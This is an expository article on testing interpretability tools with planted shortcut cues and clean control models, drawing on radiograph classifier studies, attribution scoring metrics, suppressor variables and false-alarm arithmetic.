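# Planted Shortcuts and Negative Controls for Testing Interpretability Tools

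## Why interpretability tools need cases with known answers

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out what a trained machine-learning model bases its outputs on. People often use them because they suspect the model has learned something that merely correlated with the right answer in its training data. But nobody knows what the tool should find in an ordinary model, so nobody can check whether its answer is right. Researchers can get a case with a known answer in two ways. They can insert a misleading cue into the training data, confirm that the model depends on it, and see whether the tool finds it. They can also run the tool where they know there is nothing to find and see whether it reports something anyway.

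Ordinary cases, where the right answer isn't known in advance, are hard to judge, and chest radiographs are an example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks (image classifiers built from layers of small learned filters) to recognise pneumonia on images from several American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Radiology technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens often differ between sites. A network can therefore use the token to help identify the hospital, and score well on pneumonia without using the part of the image that shows the lungs.

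Suppose that such a network comes with heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that counted most, and that one patient's map highlights the lower lung. This rules out very little, because the highlighted area may mark evidence about the hospital. When Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital, about 36 of the 49 regions in an average NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Some cues are also invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) recounts earlier work by the same group in which classifiers for Alzheimer's disease exploited patients' sex and race through features of brain scans that a viewer could not make out. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) scored how strongly heatmaps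 concentrated on the chest across 303,768 decisions for each of two models. Wrong findings usually had maps as anatomically plausible as correct ones. The study tested for errors rather than reliance on a tag, but its result seriously weakens the idea that a plausible map is evidence of a sound decision.

A heatmap that highlights a possible shortcut doesn't prove that the model relies on it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested networks that sort hand radiographs by age group. On images with a hospital tag, heatmaps moderately resembled the tag even when it hardly ever changed the network's answer. Heatmaps often highlight both relevant anatomy and possible shortcuts. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the highlighted areas included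 the lower lungs as well as monitor wiring and written annotations, and the researchers could say only that highlighting the wiring and annotations possibly represented reliance on them.

An experiment on the image does settle the matter. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, also began with heatmaps that highlighted the left-right markers. They then swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, and the predicted odds of COVID moved with the marker. The change was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

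### Shortcuts, reliance and the limits of test accuracy

A shortcut, or spurious feature, is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Whether a connection counts as real depends on what people want from the model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of sorting birds into land and water species. A watery background is a shortcut if the aim is to classify by the bird's own traits, but a legitimate feature if the aim is to classify by habitat. The correlation between waterbirds and watery backgrounds exists in nature, while other correlations arise only from how someone collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird photos and none of the landbird photos.

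The word "shortcut" sometimes refers to a feature and sometimes to the decision rule that a model builds on it. It is clearer to use "shortcut" only for the feature and "reliance" for the model's dependence on it. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest of the input fixed, changes the model's output.

Test accuracy can fail to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, because the test set usually comes from the same pool as the training data and contains the same shortcut. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the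 moons are smaller. All three work equally well on new pictures with the same layout, so test accuracy doesn't show which one the network learned. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved.

The pneumonia networks followed the same pattern on real data. The area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure, is the chance that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Knowing the hospital helps only when the test mixes hospitals, and ranking the combined images by hospital alone gives 0.861. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the network's AUC fell to 0.815.

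Testing a model at a new hospital is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the model relies on a shortcut. A drop in its score can come from a shortcut that fails there, but also from different patients or labelling habits. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at other hospitals, so a model that uses shortcuts like these may still score well there.

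### How the main tools work

Most interpretability tools examine either the relation between a model's input and output or the model's activations, which are the numbers its intermediate layers compute. Attribution methods mainly examine the relation between input and output. They score each part of an input for its contribution to the output, and for images the scores form a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

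Gradient-based attribution measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. For an image x and a class score S, the map is the derivative E = ∂S/∂x, with one value for each colour channel of each pixel, as in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). Grad-CAM, a coarser variant common in medical imaging, takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part.

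Perturbation-based attribution alters parts of the input and records how the output changes. LIME divides an image into patches, blanks out many random subsets of them (Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 variants per image) and fits a simple linear model whose weights become the patches' scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average effect on the output when it is added to each possible combination of the other features. An image has too many combinations of pixels to test them all, so software estimates the value. Chapagai and colleagues estimated it from gradients, so perturbation-based and gradient-based methods overlap.

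A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations, without changing the model. To build a linear probe for the hospital tag, a researcher runs tagged and untagged radiographs through the model, saves the activations of one layer, and fits a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups.

A concept vector is a direction in activation space that separates examples of a concept from other examples. TCAV, the best-known method that uses concept vectors, finds the direction from a set of pictures with a concept, such as stripes, and a set without it. It then calculates the share of images in a class for which a small step in that direction would raise the class score.

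A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Training rewards the network for reconstructing the activations closely and penalises it for using many features at once. Researchers name the features only after training, by looking at the inputs that activate each one. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers had applied the method to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

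Testers must name the suspected shortcut before they can use probes or concept vectors to look for it. Attribution methods and sparse autoencoders do not require this, but someone still has to recognise the shortcut in an attribution map or a long list of features.

### Controls, in the laboratory and on a model

Laboratories routinely use samples with known answers to check tests that can give both false positives and false negatives. One such test is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. Contamination can produce a signal from a sample that lacks the target, which Banasik, Stanisławska-Sachadyn and Sachadyn (2016), in *A simple modification of PCR thermal profile applied to evade persisting contamination*, trace to stray material in the mixing or in the reagents. Something in a sample can also inhibit the reaction and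 hide a target that is there. *Bacterial and Viral Pathogens with One Health Relevance in Invasive Raccoons* took the standard precaution of including in every run a sample that had to test positive and a tube of water free of DNA and RNA. A signal from the water means contamination, while no signal from the known positive means that the run might have missed the pathogen in any raccoon.

The known sample is a positive control, in which the tester knows that the effect is present and checks whether the tool finds it. The water is a negative control, used to check whether the tool reports an effect that the tester knows is absent. *Negative controls and how to use them* describes how epidemiologists use negative controls to detect and correct bias in observational data. Both kinds of control depend on prior knowledge, which *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes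 Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) includes in its definition of a control. The paper recounts a brain-stimulation experiment in which response accuracy changed in some people who received no stimulation, so any such change in the treated groups called for caution.

Researchers have to measure whether a neural network relies on a cue before they can use the network as a control. A network trained on tagged images may have ignored the tag, and one trained without tags may still react to them. Adebayo and colleagues measure this reliance, then run two kinds of model, each on inputs with the cue and inputs without it. The planted model relies on a shortcut that the researchers inserted. The clean model had the same training without the shortcut, and the researchers have confirmed that it does not rely on that cue.

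| | Input with the cue | Input without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Planted model | The tool should identify the cue as a main reason for the output. | The tool should not claim that the cue is in the input, but ideally it should still show that this model differs from a clean one. |
| Clean model | The tool should not identify the cue as a reason, although it is in plain view. | The tool should not report the cue; any report here is background noise. |

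The positive control is to run the tool on the planted model with inputs that contain the cue. The most informative negative control is to run it on the clean model with the same inputs, because only the model has changed. A tool that just picks out conspicuous objects will do well on the planted model, but it will also highlight the cue on the clean model.

A tool's output is hard to judge when a model with a planted shortcut receives an input without the cue. Birchfield (2026) gives a small example in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, lecture notes that a language model largely wrote and that serve better as illustration than as evidence. A network learned to rely on a white square in the corner of a picture. On pictures with the square, the peak of a plain gradient map fell in that corner 96% of the time and the peak of Grad-CAM 100% of the time. For a network that had never trained on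 the square, both figures were zero. On pictures without the square, the figures for the planted network were still 56% and 92%. Birchfield counts the 92% in Grad-CAM's favour because the map reveals the model's reliance on the corner even when the square is absent. It could also be counted as a mistake, because the map highlights an empty corner. The right reading depends on whether the tester wants to explain the model or this one output. Even for the one output, the map may be correct, because the model may treat a missing square as evidence for the other class.

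Testers need to include the case where a model trained with a planted shortcut is given images without it, because someone who doesn't suspect that a model relies on a hospital tag may only have untagged images to examine. Adebayo and colleagues use this case to imitate that situation. If the model's explanations look just like those of a model trained without the shortcut, the tool has not revealed the problem.

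### Present, encoded and used

A claim that a model "picks up on" the hospital tag can mean that the tag is present in the input, that the model encodes it in its activations, or that the model uses it to reach its output. Inspecting the image shows whether a visible tag is present, and a probe can show that a layer encodes it. Showing directly that the model uses the tag requires changing the tag while holding everything else fixed.

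Even careful authors sometimes confuse the information an image contains with the information a model uses. The well-known heatmap of the metal token came from a network that Zech and colleagues trained to name the hospital, which recognised 99.95% of NIH images. It shows that the images contain information about the hospital and that a network can learn to extract it. Geirhos and colleagues, in retelling the case, attribute both the near-perfect recognition of hospitals and the token to the pneumonia classifier itself. The evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital comes from a separate experiment that varied the pneumonia rates in the training data. When both hospitals had the same rate, a network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Those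 networks clearly used the image's origin, but the experiment doesn't show whether they detected it from the token or from some fainter trace.

The difference between what a network encodes and what it uses matters most for probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists as a separate failure the practice of reporting that a concept is decodable from activations as if this showed that the network computes it. Probes recover some information even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Sparse autoencoder features have the same limit. A feature that fires on hospital tags shows that the activations encode the tag, but researchers have to alter the feature and observe the output to learn whether the network uses it. TCAV provides more evidence of use than a probe because it measures how the class score responds to a change in the activations along the concept's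 direction. However, that change is artificial, so the response is weaker evidence than a response to a real tag.

Changing the input can also fail to reveal cues that a network is able to use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so disabling one of them changes nothing. Similarly, if a radiograph's token and brightness both reveal which hospital it came from, erasing the token may not change the output, even though the network would have relied on the token if it were the only clue.

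## Planting a shortcut and confirming that the model uses it

To plant a shortcut, researchers add a cue to the training examples of a target class and train a model on the modified data. They then test whether the model relies on the cue.

Adebayo and colleagues describe the insertion as a contamination function, SCF(x, y, c), which takes an input x, its label y and a cue c, and returns an altered input. One of their functions pastes a hospital tag reading "MGH" only onto the hand radiographs of children who have not reached puberty. They then train the network as usual on the resulting images, with the labels unchanged. Using the tag is an easy way for the network to reduce its error, but nothing in the procedure forces it to do so. The group did the same with knee radiographs and photographs of dog breeds. Each cue marked a single class, so the tag should count towards "pre-puberty" and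 no other class.

### What makes a cue hard to find

Some planted cues are easier for a person to see than others. Besides the tag, Adebayo and colleagues planted a pair of vertical stripes, which is just as conspicuous, and a slight background blur, which is easy to miss. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, altered bird photographs in five ways (blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise and a watermark) and varied the strength of each, for example by changing the watermark's font size. The faint cues are the more useful test because a person can often spot a large watermark without any tool.

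Cues also differ in how much of the input they occupy. A tag sits in one corner, so testers can check whether a heatmap highlights that corner. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) darkened half of the animal photographs in a training set and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. This cue has no location, so they split each image into hue, lightness and saturation and measured how much of the attribution went to lightness.

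Some cues predict the label only in combination. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments on beer reviews, the articles in the first half of a review were all "a" or all "the" depending on the label, while those in the second half were chosen at random, so an article predicted the label only in the first half. An extreme case is a label that is positive when two signals have the same sign and negative when the signs differ. Neither signal predicts the label alone, so a tester who examines them one at a time will find nothing.

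Finally, a cue may appear with the label every time or only some of the time. The MGH tag appeared on every pre-puberty radiograph. In another experiment by Clark and colleagues, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark over part of the image. Guessing from the watermark alone would be right 80% of the time, so a network can still improve a lot by using features of the animal. An imperfect cue like this is closer to shortcuts in real data, but it makes the expected finding harder to define.

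### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance with what they call a spurious score. For a cue c, its target class j and a network whose predicted class for an input x is f(x), the score is

SC(c, j) = P[ f(SCF(x, y, c)) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j ].

The testers take images that lack the cue and that the network does not already assign to the target class. They add the cue to each image, whatever its true class, and score the network by the share of images it now assigns to the target class. A network that scores above 0.85 counts as planted. A clean network must score below 0.1 for every combination of class and cue. With three cues and hand radiographs sorted into five age groups, that means 15 scores.

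Here is an example with invented counts for three networks, each tested on 1,000 untagged radiographs.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already classed as pre-puberty | 200 | 190 | 210 |
| Left to test | 800 | 810 | 790 |
| Switch to pre-puberty when tagged | 712 | 41 | 355 |
| Spurious score | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Network A is a planted model. Network B passes as clean for this tag and this class. Network C relies on the tag too much to be clean but not enough to be planted, so it can't serve as either control. Leaving out the images that were already in the target class changes the result for Network B. If the testers counted every tagged image classified as pre-puberty, Network B would have 231 out of 1,000 and would fail the cut-off, although the tag moved only 41 of them.

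The score counts only changes in the predicted class. If a tag raised the probability of pre-puberty from 0.1 to 0.4 on every image, but another class still had the highest probability, the score would be zero even though the network relied on the tag. "Clean" means that the network relies on the cue very little, so testers who need a stricter standard should also record the change in probability.

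### Why inserting the cue is not enough

A network may ignore a cue that predicts the label perfectly. Zhou and colleagues note that a network that can detect cancer from the tissue in an X-ray may never use a watermark that gives the same answer. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows that language models also ignore some naturally occurring shortcuts in text. It studied models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared. The study tested ten surface patterns of this kind on two widely used models trained on the same data, and found that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. In a separate test on sentiment, the models relied on none of the candidate patterns.

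A network may also use the cue alongside the real signal. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put all their birds in front of a sky and all their dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network classified 97% of empty backgrounds correctly, which the researchers took as evidence that it had learned the false association. They then compared heatmaps with an ideal map that attributed the prediction entirely to the background. But Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on either the background or the animal alone. High accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that a network can use the background, but not that it ignores the animal when both are present. A tool that highlighted both could therefore score worse even if it was correct.

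The spurious score is better evidence because the testers add the tag to an intact radiograph, where the anatomy can also affect the prediction. But the 2022 study also treats a map that credits only the tag as ideal. A score above 0.85 shows that the tag usually outweighs the bones, but it doesn't show that the bones have no effect.

The network may instead rely on a by-product of the insertion. Clark and colleagues point out that their watermark brightens the area beneath it and adds sharp edges, and a network could use either property without responding to the watermark's shape. A pasted tag can leave a hard border. If researchers save only the altered images a second time, compression can leave faint traces across the whole picture. If the network uses the border or the traces, testers would wrongly reject a heatmap that correctly highlights them. Researchers can reduce this risk by processing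 all classes alike, for instance by pasting a blank patch of the same size onto the other images and saving every file the same number of times.

### Removing, swapping and moving the cue

Removing a planted cue is easy because the researchers still have the original image, so they can compare the network's output on two versions that differ only in the cue. With a natural shortcut, they have to fill in the part of the image behind it, and the fill may itself affect the output. Removing a natural cue from text also takes several steps. In Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure, one language model rewrites a passage to remove the suspect pattern while keeping the meaning. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The researchers conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern only if the rewriting lowers the probability of the associated label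 by more than a set amount and the drop is statistically significant.

Swapping a cue between images puts it in conflict with the true label, as when DeGrave and colleagues exchanged the markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative radiograph. Researchers can also swap cues across a whole test set. Clark and colleagues, for example, trained networks on three versions of their cat and dog photographs and tested each network on all three.

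| Training images | AUC, watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | AUC, watermark on half of each | AUC, no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that the network learned to use the planted watermark. It performed best when the watermark was still more common on dogs and worst when it was equally common on both animals. Removing the watermark lowered performance less, probably because its absence pushed every image towards "cat" and left the ranking of the images largely intact. When half of the images of each animal carried the watermark, it pushed many cats above dogs in the ranking. A test set in which the cue is misleading is therefore a more sensitive check than one without the cue. The drop was larger still for the lightness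 cue, where the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64.

The last row matters for the negative control. A network that had never trained on a watermark still dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 when most dogs and few cats carried one, so a cue can evidently affect a network trained without it.

Moving the cue shows whether the network relies on the cue or on its location. If a tag was always in the top left corner during training, the network may respond to the tag anywhere, to the tag only in that corner, or to any bright object there. To distinguish these cases, researchers can paste the tag elsewhere and paste a different bright object in the corner. Clark and colleagues also trained networks with the watermark in varying positions, so that no single location could serve as the cue.

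The position of a cue also affects which part of the image a tool should highlight. Zhou and colleagues describe a data set in which positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A network could recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, so testers who accepted only the bottom edge might reject a heatmap that correctly highlights the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept every pixel that inserting a watermark could have changed for any class.

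### Relabelling the data so that only the cue can succeed

Researchers can also design the data so that high accuracy is impossible without the cue. In a task with two classes, Zhou and colleagues first keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new label. The original content of the image no longer determines the label, so a network that ignores the cue can be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time on average, while one that uses it can be right every time. Any expected accuracy above the limit therefore proves that the network uses the cue.

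Suppose that r is 0.8 and the test set has 200 images. A network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most 80%. It could still score 82% or more by luck about a quarter of the time, so a result of 82% is only weak evidence that a network uses the cue. The chance that it would score 95% or more is below one in a hundred million.

At r = 0.5 the labels are random and only the cue carries information. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way on pairs of similar bird species and tested the tools only on the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy on the test images. The other 30% show that a network may not learn to use the cue reliably even when it has nothing else to learn from.

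This certainty requires a less realistic test, because a real shortcut competes with a real signal, and at r = 0.5 there is no real signal left. Higher values of r restore the signal, but then the tool should divide the credit between the cue and the original image, and the correct split is less obvious. Zhou and colleagues derive a minimum share for the cue from the Shapley value. With r = 0.8 and a nearly perfect network, the cue alone raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. If the original image is added first and raises accuracy to 0.8, the cue adds only 0.2. The cue's average contribution is 0.35 out of a total gain of 0.5, or 70% of the credit. Its share is higher if the network makes less use of the original image than it could. In general the minimum is 1.5 − r, which falls from 100% when the labels are random (r = 0.5) to 50% when they are intact (r = 1).

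### A feature that the model needs but that does not predict the label

A model can rely on a feature that carries no information about the label on its own. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 and a disturbance d is −2, 0 or 2, with all six combinations equally likely. One measurement is x1 = y + d, and a second records only the disturbance, so x2 = d. The classifier x1 − x2 removes the disturbance and recovers y exactly.

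| y | d | x1 = y + d | x2 = d | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Every value of x2 occurs once with each label, so x2 alone predicts the label no better than chance. The best guess from x1 alone is right two times in three, because −1 and 1 occur with both labels. Together, x1 and x2 always determine the label. The model does rely on x2. If x1 stays at 1 and x2 changes from 0 to 2, the output flips from 1 to −1. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

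Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an everyday example. A doctor tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. In their simplified formula, diabetes raises the reading by 40 and each unit of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4, so a breakfast with 100 units raises the reading as much as diabetes does. A good model therefore subtracts the effect of breakfast. An attribution method then gives carbohydrate a negative score for diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

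Here, x2 does not predict y in the data, but the model's output depends on x2. By the definitions used so far, the model relies on x2, yet x2 is not a shortcut, because a shortcut has to predict the label in the training data. Conversely, a planted tag that predicts the label is a shortcut even if the network ignores it.

Researchers disagree about whether a tool that credits x2 has made a mistake. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that such credit misleads users. They propose that a method should, at minimum, assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the label, a requirement they call the statistical association property. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and several other popular methods don't meet this requirement. In practice, they argue, someone looking for shortcuts needs to find features that carry information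 about the label, and a method that also highlights suppressors can't separate the two. If a hiring model gives weight to sex, for example, it may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another measurement.

Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model like x1 − x2 "uses" x2. If the disturbance changes in the real world, x1 and x2 change together and the output stays the same. The output changes only when a tester edits x2 and leaves x1 alone. Much of the disagreement is about which of these changes should determine whether the model uses x2. Tests that delete a feature and measure the loss of accuracy don't resolve it, because they also edit one feature at a time. In the example above, deleting x2 cuts accuracy from 100% to 67%, so these tests seem to justify crediting x2.

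Some methods do give the suppressor no credit. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows that in linear models, the problem comes from weights that mainly serve to cancel the disturbance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found that the methods that assign a suppressor zero importance do so by accounting for the correlation between features. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) counts credit to a suppressor as a false positive, as its title indicates. It builds on a method that replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example, the output equals y and x2 equals d, which are independent, so the covariance is zero and x2 receives no credit.

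The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should describe what the model computes. It is clearest in the debate over Shapley values, which require a rule for filling in the features that are left out. The interventional rule ignores their correlation with the known features, while the observational rule takes it into account. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional rule as the right way to drop a feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the question. They trained a model to predict mortality without giving it people's body mass index, and the observational rule still assigned importance to the index because it correlates with features that the model did use. Assigning importance to an unused feature would be a serious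 error when explaining why a bank's model refused a loan, but it can help a biologist who wants to know which genes matter, regardless of the model. For most uses of explanation methods, Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model.

Both rules give the suppressor a nonzero attribution. When x1 is −1 and x2 is −2, the output is 1, and the interventional rule gives −1 to x1 and 2 to x2. The observational rule gives each feature half, because each value alone leaves the label undecided and x2 settles it only once x1 is known. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) treats association alone and association given other features as separate questions, and warns that no single score can answer both. In 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still called the choice between the two rules a source of controversy.

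The statistical association property is also too strict when applied to one feature at a time. If the label depends on whether two signals have the same sign, neither signal alone is associated with the label, so crediting either one would violate the property even though together they determine the label. Martin and Haufe accept that judging features one at a time is not enough, and propose using causal knowledge to decide which credit is spurious.

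In a test of whether tools detect reliance, a tool is correct to credit a suppressor, because changing that feature changes the model's output. Haufe and colleagues are right about the next step, though, because a user who takes that credit as proof of a shortcut may remove a feature that was improving the model. Suppressors also affect how researchers build a clean model. If half of the cat pictures and half of the dog pictures have a watermark, it doesn't help identify the animal, but a network may still use it to correct for the part of the picture under the watermark. Balancing a cue across the classes stops it from being a shortcut but doesn't guarantee that the network ignores it.

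## Turning an explanation into a detection rate and a false-alarm rate

Researchers need a rule for deciding when a tool has found the shortcut, because a heatmap consists of thousands of numbers and two people can read it differently. They reduce each explanation to one number for how much credit it gives the cue, combine the numbers from many images into a score for the model, and flag the model if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate (sensitivity) is the share of planted models they flag, and the false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity) is the share of clean models they flag.

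### Scoring a single explanation

Most scores for heatmaps need a mask, which is the set of pixels that the cue occupies. The simplest score is the sum of the attribution inside the mask divided by the sum over the whole image. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls this relevance mass accuracy. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores the mask's share of the image area, so a score of 5% is high for a tiny tag but no better than chance for a patch that covers 5% of the image. If a method also gives negative values, they can cancel positive ones in the total and make the score meaningless.

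Precision among the top k features is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask. The CLEVR-XAI paper sets k to the number of pixels in the mask, so a perfect map scores 100%. If k is larger than that, the maximum score is lower. For example, if k is 500 and the mask has 100 pixels, no map can score above 20%. The measure also does not reflect how much higher the top k pixels score than the rest.

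The AUC can score a heatmap in the same way it scores a classifier. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) treats the pixels in the cue's mask as the positive cases and the attribution as the prediction. The AUC is then the chance that a random pixel in the cue has a higher attribution than a random pixel elsewhere. This score doesn't require choosing k, but it can be high even when a small cue is not among the pixels with the highest attribution.

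Suppose a radiograph is 100 × 100 pixels and contains a 10 × 10 pixel tag. Three invented heatmaps of it would score as follows.

| Heatmap | Attribution inside the tag | Precision among the top 100 pixels | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole tag is evenly bright, and a faint haze outside it holds 40% of the attribution | 60% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Only 25 of the tag's pixels are bright and the others are blank, with the same haze outside | 60% | 25% | 0.25 |
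| 500 pixels of bone hold 90% of the attribution, the tag holds 10%, and the rest is blank | 10% | 0% | 0.95 |

The second map correctly highlights part of the tag, perhaps the edges of its letters, yet it has the worst AUC. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) points out that such scores assume a good explanation covers the whole mask, when a classifier may need only part of an object, such as a face rather than a whole body. The third map would lead almost any reader to the bones, yet its AUC is 0.95 because the tag outranks the 9,400 pixels outside both the tag and the bones.

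Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the heatmap with an ideal map that is bright on the cue and dark everywhere else. Adebayo and colleagues use it for heatmaps in the three measures of their 2022 study. In each small window, the two maps have mean brightnesses m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and a covariance c, and

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + A)(2c + B) / [(m₁² + m₂² + A)(v₁ + v₂ + B)],

where A and B are small constants that prevent division by zero. Testers average the result over all windows, and identical maps score 1. Two blank windows also score 1, so a completely blank heatmap would score more than 0.95 on the small tag above. With the usual constants, a uniform haze at 5% of full brightness cuts the score of a window that should be blank from 1 to about 0.04. A map that highlights the tag but has a faint haze can therefore score far below one that highlights nothing.

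Some tools rank named features or regions instead of pixels, so testers can record the cue's rank. But something always ranks first, even if the model barely responds to anything. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to increase one clinical feature of a skin lesion at a time and recorded the change in a classifier's output. They also ran the procedure on 18 classifiers they had trained on shuffled melanoma labels. Pigmentation had the largest effect in 11 of the 18, though the effect was usually weak. A rule based on rank and statistical significance would have accepted four of them as classifiers trained to detect pigmentation.

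The group got better results with a margin, calculated by subtracting the largest competing effect from the target feature's effect and dividing the difference by the spread of the classifier's outputs. This separated seven of eight real pigmentation classifiers from all 18 with shuffled labels. It did not help with regression structures, another feature of skin lesions, where even the real classifiers had margins near zero.

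### From a score to a flag

A score of 0.3 is hard to interpret until testers know the typical scores for clean models. They can set the threshold at a level that few clean models exceed, then measure the detection and false-alarm rates on new models. Scores also need a common scale. One of Rahman and colleagues' rules required the largest effect in a classifier with shuffled labels to be less than 0.25 times the typical largest effect in the melanoma classifiers. The ratio was 0.023, well below the limit, but mainly because the shuffled-label classifier's outputs hardly varied. After the researchers divided each effect by the spread of the outputs, the ratio was 0.47, above the limit.

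A statistical test can replace a threshold on the score. Ravuru and Srivastava take texts that contain a suspect word but whose true label differs from the one associated with it, and measure how often the model predicts the associated label anyway. The word passes this first screening if that rate is significantly higher than in texts without the word. The result depends heavily on the number of texts. If the rates are 20% and 15%, the difference just misses significance at the usual 5% level with 300 texts in each group, but with 3,000 the p-value is far below 5%. Testers who want to find shortcuts that matter should therefore require a minimum difference as well as a low p-value.

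Tools that check many features have more chances to be wrong. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that testing 512 interventions without correction inflates false positives. At the 5% level, about 26 would look significant even if none had a real effect. If one such result is enough to flag a model, nearly every clean model will be flagged. To measure the false-alarm rate, testers therefore have to run the whole search on each clean model, not just the test for the planted cue.

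The timing of the rule also matters, because testers who have seen the scores can nearly always find a threshold that gives good results. Rahman and colleagues wrote each rule into their code before the run that tested it, and reported that the first one failed. They chose the later rules knowing this, so passing them is somewhat weaker evidence than passing the first would have been.

### Why most flags can be wrong

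Suppose a tool flags 40 of 50 models with a planted shortcut and 5 of 50 clean models. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Of its 45 flags, 40 (89%) are correct, but that percentage depends on the researchers having planted a shortcut in half of the models.

Now suppose that 5% of the models in real use have such a shortcut. Among 1,000 models, the tool would flag 40 of the 50 that have it and 95 of the 950 that don't. Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, would be right. In general, if a share b of models has the shortcut, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of correct flags is

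bd / [bd + (1 − b)f].

A negative result from the same tool is more reassuring, because only 10 of the 865 unflagged models, or 1.2%, would have the shortcut. The tool could therefore help in choosing which models to examine more closely, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to withdraw a model.

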